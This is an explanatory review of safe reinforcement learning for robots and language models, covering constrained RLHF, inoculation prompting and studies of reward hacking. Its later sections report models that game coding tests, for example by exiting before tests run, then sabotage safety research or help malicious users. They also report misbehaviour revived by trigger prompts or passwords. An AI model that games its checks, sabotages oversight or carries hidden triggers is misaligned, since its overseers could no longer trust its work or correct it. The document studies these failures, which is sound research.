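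The added caution did not noticeably reduce performance. On the car it improved performance, because policies from domain randomization drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, policies trained with SPiDR completed every trial without falling. Policies trained with RAMU, an earlier method for coping with model error, succeeded in 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest. The researchers used RAMU's default settings, and tuning might have helped.

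In six further tests, the researchers trained in one simulator and evaluated in another. SPiDR met the limit in all six, while domain randomization met it in none. In the racing test, the training simulator lacked some effects present in the test simulator, and only SPiDR met the limit. Disagreement among simulators can evidently help even when all of them are incomplete, but this is not guaranteed for a new robot.

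### Learning on the machine itself

A robot that continues to learn after leaving the simulator can correct the simulator's errors, but its mistakes now do real damage. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER, their algorithm that uses a safe fallback policy, on a real race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the fallback and met the constraint throughout.

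The fallback remained available during these measurements, so they reflect the safety of the combined system, not of the new policy alone. In simulation, SOOPER met the constraint throughout learning on five tasks where the fallback had been trained under different physics. It performed at least as well as any competing method that also met the constraint.

Some robots can learn safely without a policy from a simulator. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) adjust the weights of the reward terms while the robot learns. A physical four-legged robot trained this way learned to walk from scratch within an hour and never fell. Their method also had almost no violations in repeated training of a 60-kilogram robot, and earned up to 50 percent more of the main reward than comparable methods. A robot can start walking cautiously and improve gradually, so these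 results don't show that one could learn to leap a gap without ever falling short.

Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found another way to reduce how much strict safety slows learning. They started from a safety layer that weakens movement both towards and away from a boundary, which makes it hard for a robot near the boundary to return to a safer position. Their version weakens only movement towards the boundary. In simulated robot tasks, this made learning significantly faster without loosening the constraint. The safety guarantee still requires an accurate model of the robot and its constraints, and they have not tested the new version on hardware.

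### Falls, damage and harm to people

The failures in these robot trials vary in how harmful they are. On the sideways stairs, the Solo-12 policies that treated speed as a reward succeeded less than half the time, often because the robot would not walk over the stairs, which left it intact. A RAMU policy that failed on the Go1 made the robot fall. A success rate counts both outcomes as failures, so a designer can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

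Most of the safety constraints concern the robot itself. Torque limits protect its motors, and limits on foot force stop it from hitting the ground too hard. The race car's obstacles were stationary tyres. None of the trials measured harm to people, and a robot could meet all these limits while walking into a child, because nothing in its training would have penalized that.

The number of trials would also be too small for that purpose. If each of the five SPiDR policies for the Go1 had ten trials, 50 runs without a fall would still be consistent with a fall in about one run in 17. That rate may be acceptable for a light robot in a laboratory. For a heavy robot on a staircase that people use, a designer would need far more trials and a cost function that counts contact with people separately from damage to the robot.

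## Language models trained under loosened rules

For a language model, a hazardous state is a harmful or rule-breaking output, such as instructions for a weapon or a program that cheats its tests. The designer scores each output with either a cost model or a fixed test. A cost model is a second neural network trained on people's judgements of harm. A fixed test applies a rule that a computer can check, such as a limit on length.

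Much of the gridworld framework also applies to language models. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), each response is an episode, and the designer can limit its cost with the same algorithms. But while a gridworld's rules fix which tiles are lava, a cost model can mistake a harmful answer for a safe one, and training then favours the harmful answers it misses. A language model also starts with associations learned from an enormous amount of text, so permission to cheat on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. It can also read that permission, whereas most gridworld agents never observe their cost limit.

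### A budget for tokens

The closest test of a tightening limit on language models concerns response length rather than harm. Tzannetos and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in few tokens, using their adaptive rule, which sets the strictest budget that the model can meet about half the time. A response earned a reward of 1 only if it was correct and within the budget. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, the deployment budget was 10 percent of the length of the original model's response to the same question.

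These are the results on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, with the models running on an Apple M1 computer:

| Budget in training | Correct | Correct and within the deployment budget | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 77% | 0% | 138 tokens |
| No budget | 91% | 0% | 121 tokens |
| Strict throughout | 61% | 61% | 5 tokens |
| Tightened gradually | 74% | 74% | 3 tokens |

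Training without a budget produced the most accurate model, but its answers were far too long. Gradually tightening the budget lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points and cut the response time from about 8 seconds to 0.6.

Tzannetos and colleagues also tested a second set of problems, GSM8K, and a second model with 7 billion parameters. Across the four combinations of problem set and model, the adaptive rule finished with 53 to 74 percent of answers correct and within budget. The strict budget finished at 0 percent in three of them. In the fourth, SVAMP with Qwen, it was at 0 percent after 100,000 episodes but reached 59 percent by 250,000. Strict training can therefore succeed if the model happens to produce short correct answers often enough. A fixed exponential schedule finished between 10 and 55 percent. Each question had its own budget, and a single schedule didn't suit them all.

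Response length is a favourable case for relaxation. In the sample responses, the models moved from full sentences to bare equations, and sometimes to the answer alone. Each version was correct and a little shorter than the last, so the model could always improve in small steps. The original model already wrote long answers, and they did no harm. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model that has practised giving harmful answers will stop when the limit tightens.

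### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

Limiting harm requires a way to score it, and *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to provide one. In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Dai and colleagues used a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmlessness.

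*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the loss that the cost model minimizes for each pair of answers:

−log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂).

Here c₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and c₂ the cost of the safer one. The label s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term pushes the two costs apart. The other terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. For an unsafe answer, the label term adds about 0.13 to the loss if the cost is 2 and about 2.13 if it is −2.

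The language model then trains with a form of PPO-Lagrangian that applies the adjustable weight to this cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but that is hard to guarantee, so they limited the expected cost instead. This limit is also a relaxation, and it stays in place throughout training.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for the resulting problem, in which very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0. A model that gives 99 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 99 has an average of exactly 0, so it complies. If the 99 safe answers improve to −2 each, the remaining answer can have a cost of 198. In the gridworlds, costs were never negative, so a low average at least restricted how often an episode could be very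 harmful. With negative costs, that protection weakens as the other answers improve. Counting only the positive part of each cost would restore it, because safe answers could no longer cancel out violations.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. But high confidence about an average does not by itself prevent safe responses from offsetting harmful ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty, which brings back the problem of choosing a large enough penalty.

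*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several newer methods. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. In the simplest version of this constraint, the model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost, so extra safety in ordinary answers can't offset a disastrous one. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, balances helpfulness against harm while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights.

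### Asking for the behaviour in training

Inoculation prompting relaxes the rules by permitting unwanted behaviour during training. It suits cases where the training data reward such behaviour and the designer can't easily remove it. The designer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the behaviour, trains the model as usual, and leaves the instruction out at deployment. Because the instruction already prompts the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it acts without the instruction.

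*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. In one experiment, every example was a program that had the expected test result written into it and failed on other inputs. The inoculation prompts asked for such programs. With two of the four prompts, the model later wrote more correct programs than it had before training. All four did better than training with ordinary prompts and adding a safety instruction at test time.

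The method also reduced abusive replies, agreement with users' wrong answers, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the original model ignored the prompts, so the researchers couldn't rank them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that its prompts often failed to elicit the harmful behaviour they named, possibly because the original model refused.

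Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well a prompt works. In the experiment on agreeing with users, one prompt told the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective. In another paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" worked better than prompts that mentioned only being "evil".

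Wichers and colleagues also report that the designer has to know the bad behaviour in advance, and that preliminary experiments suggested protection fades with longer training. Two of their six models became more likely to behave badly when asked to. Reducing a bad behaviour also doesn't necessarily teach the good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the test of agreement with users and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's error.

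### Reward hacking that spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour. They told models about loopholes in coding tasks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training. One loophole was to end the program before any test could run.

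Models that learned to exploit these loopholes also misbehaved on unrelated tests. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training prompt describing reward hacking as acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training its Claude models.

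Permission to hack limited how far the misbehaviour spread, but the inoculated models still hacked, so a designer who also wants honest code needs something else. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that permission interrupts a link, learned from ordinary text, between cheating and being untrustworthy in general.

Two other remedies worked less well. Safety training with RLHF removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent with tools. The researchers also tried adding the permission afterwards, by rewriting the prompts of recorded episodes and fine-tuning on the edited episodes, but the model still became misaligned, especially on the agent tests.

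### Attempts to repeat the result

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models learned to hack reliably but did not consistently become misaligned more broadly. When the prompt described the loopholes, the highest average misalignment score was 6.4 percent.

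Their test of inoculation showed no clear benefit. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model six times, each with a different instruction about hacking, and the worst results on two agent tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. With one run per instruction, chance could explain the differences. They also used a setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. Later runs suggested that this setting suppresses misalignment, which would have left less for inoculation to prevent.

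Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger open model. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so a model could pass only by hacking them. Hacking without permission led to broad misalignment in five training runs. When the prompt permitted hacking, the models still learned to do it, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

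Jose and Stastny then put the permission in training documents instead of in the prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then ran the same reinforcement learning with no permission in the prompt. After reading the documents, the model approved of reward hacking when asked and held to that view in debate. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had neither the documents nor the permission. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

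The documents had already caused some misalignment on one test before the reinforcement learning began, but the result holds without that test. Documents could steer later training when they created a new link instead of opposing an old one. After reading that reward hackers favour judging actions by their consequences, the model judged actions this way more often once it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny therefore suspect that their documents were too few to overcome the existing link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model at one scale, and a larger set of documents might work. But their result shows that a model's stated acceptance of a loosened rule is poor evidence of how later training will change the model.

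### When permission becomes a trigger

In a cost-limit curriculum, the limit is a number in the training algorithm. When the designer tightens it, the agent is penalised for its old behaviour in the same situations as before and can learn to change. Inoculation prompting usually has no such strict phase. The model trains with the permission present, and the designer relies on the behaviour stopping once the permission is removed. The gridworld agents that took a forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor was absent had learned a similar dependence on context.

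The model may learn the wrong condition, passing every ordinary safety test but misbehaving when a customer's instructions happen to resemble the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found this in several experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under innocent instructions, such as one to be "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

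Another experiment used data that had trained a model to identify as Hitler when a question asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models identified as Hitler in 31 percent of their answers. The researchers trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never showed the behaviour without an instruction, but showed it in almost every answer when the training instruction was restored. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered it, in zero to 90 percent of answers depending on the model, and so did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

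The triggers may depend more on familiar words than on meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) built its training prompts around an invented token. Every prompt containing the token raised misalignment. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still elicited misalignment, though the strength varied widely between runs.

These experiments are less like Anthropic's production training than they may seem. Most used answers that another source had written, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, often with its reasoning included. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. These are the shares of misaligned answers to other questions when the training prompt was restored:

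| Model and training answers | Misaligned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answers written with reasoning, then stripped of it | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the same answers with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

GPT-4.1 also stopped reacting to innocent and opposite prompts when it was trained on its own answers, but a third model, Qwen3-32B, gained little from this. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning itself, so it is still unclear how strongly production models respond to such triggers. A harmful response to the exact training prompt is less worrying than one to an innocent prompt, since the training prompt may openly ask for bad behaviour.

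### Is the protection only conditioning?

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven inoculation experiments and argue that changing the prompt between training and testing can make a method look better than it is. What the model learns can become tied to any fixed instruction used in training, even an arbitrary one. Good traits may then fail to appear along with the bad ones at deployment, when that instruction is absent.

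Conditioning doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the bad behaviour, such as a ban on the programming language C#, protected much less. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports the same advantage over placebo prompts in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation cut their emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent, and some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the models had learned only to misbehave when given the prompt, restoring it should have removed that protection.

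Several remedies aim to separate the useful effect from the trigger. Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing the training instruction reduces dependence on its wording. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds something like the missing strict phase by restoring the inoculation prompt after training and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves the permission out of a small set of clean examples, so that the model also sees the desired behaviour during training. This reduced leakage and preserved more of the good behaviour, but the model still misbehaved when explicitly asked. The same paper tried tying the bad behaviour to a password, which makes accidental triggering less likely but leaves the behaviour available to anyone with the password.
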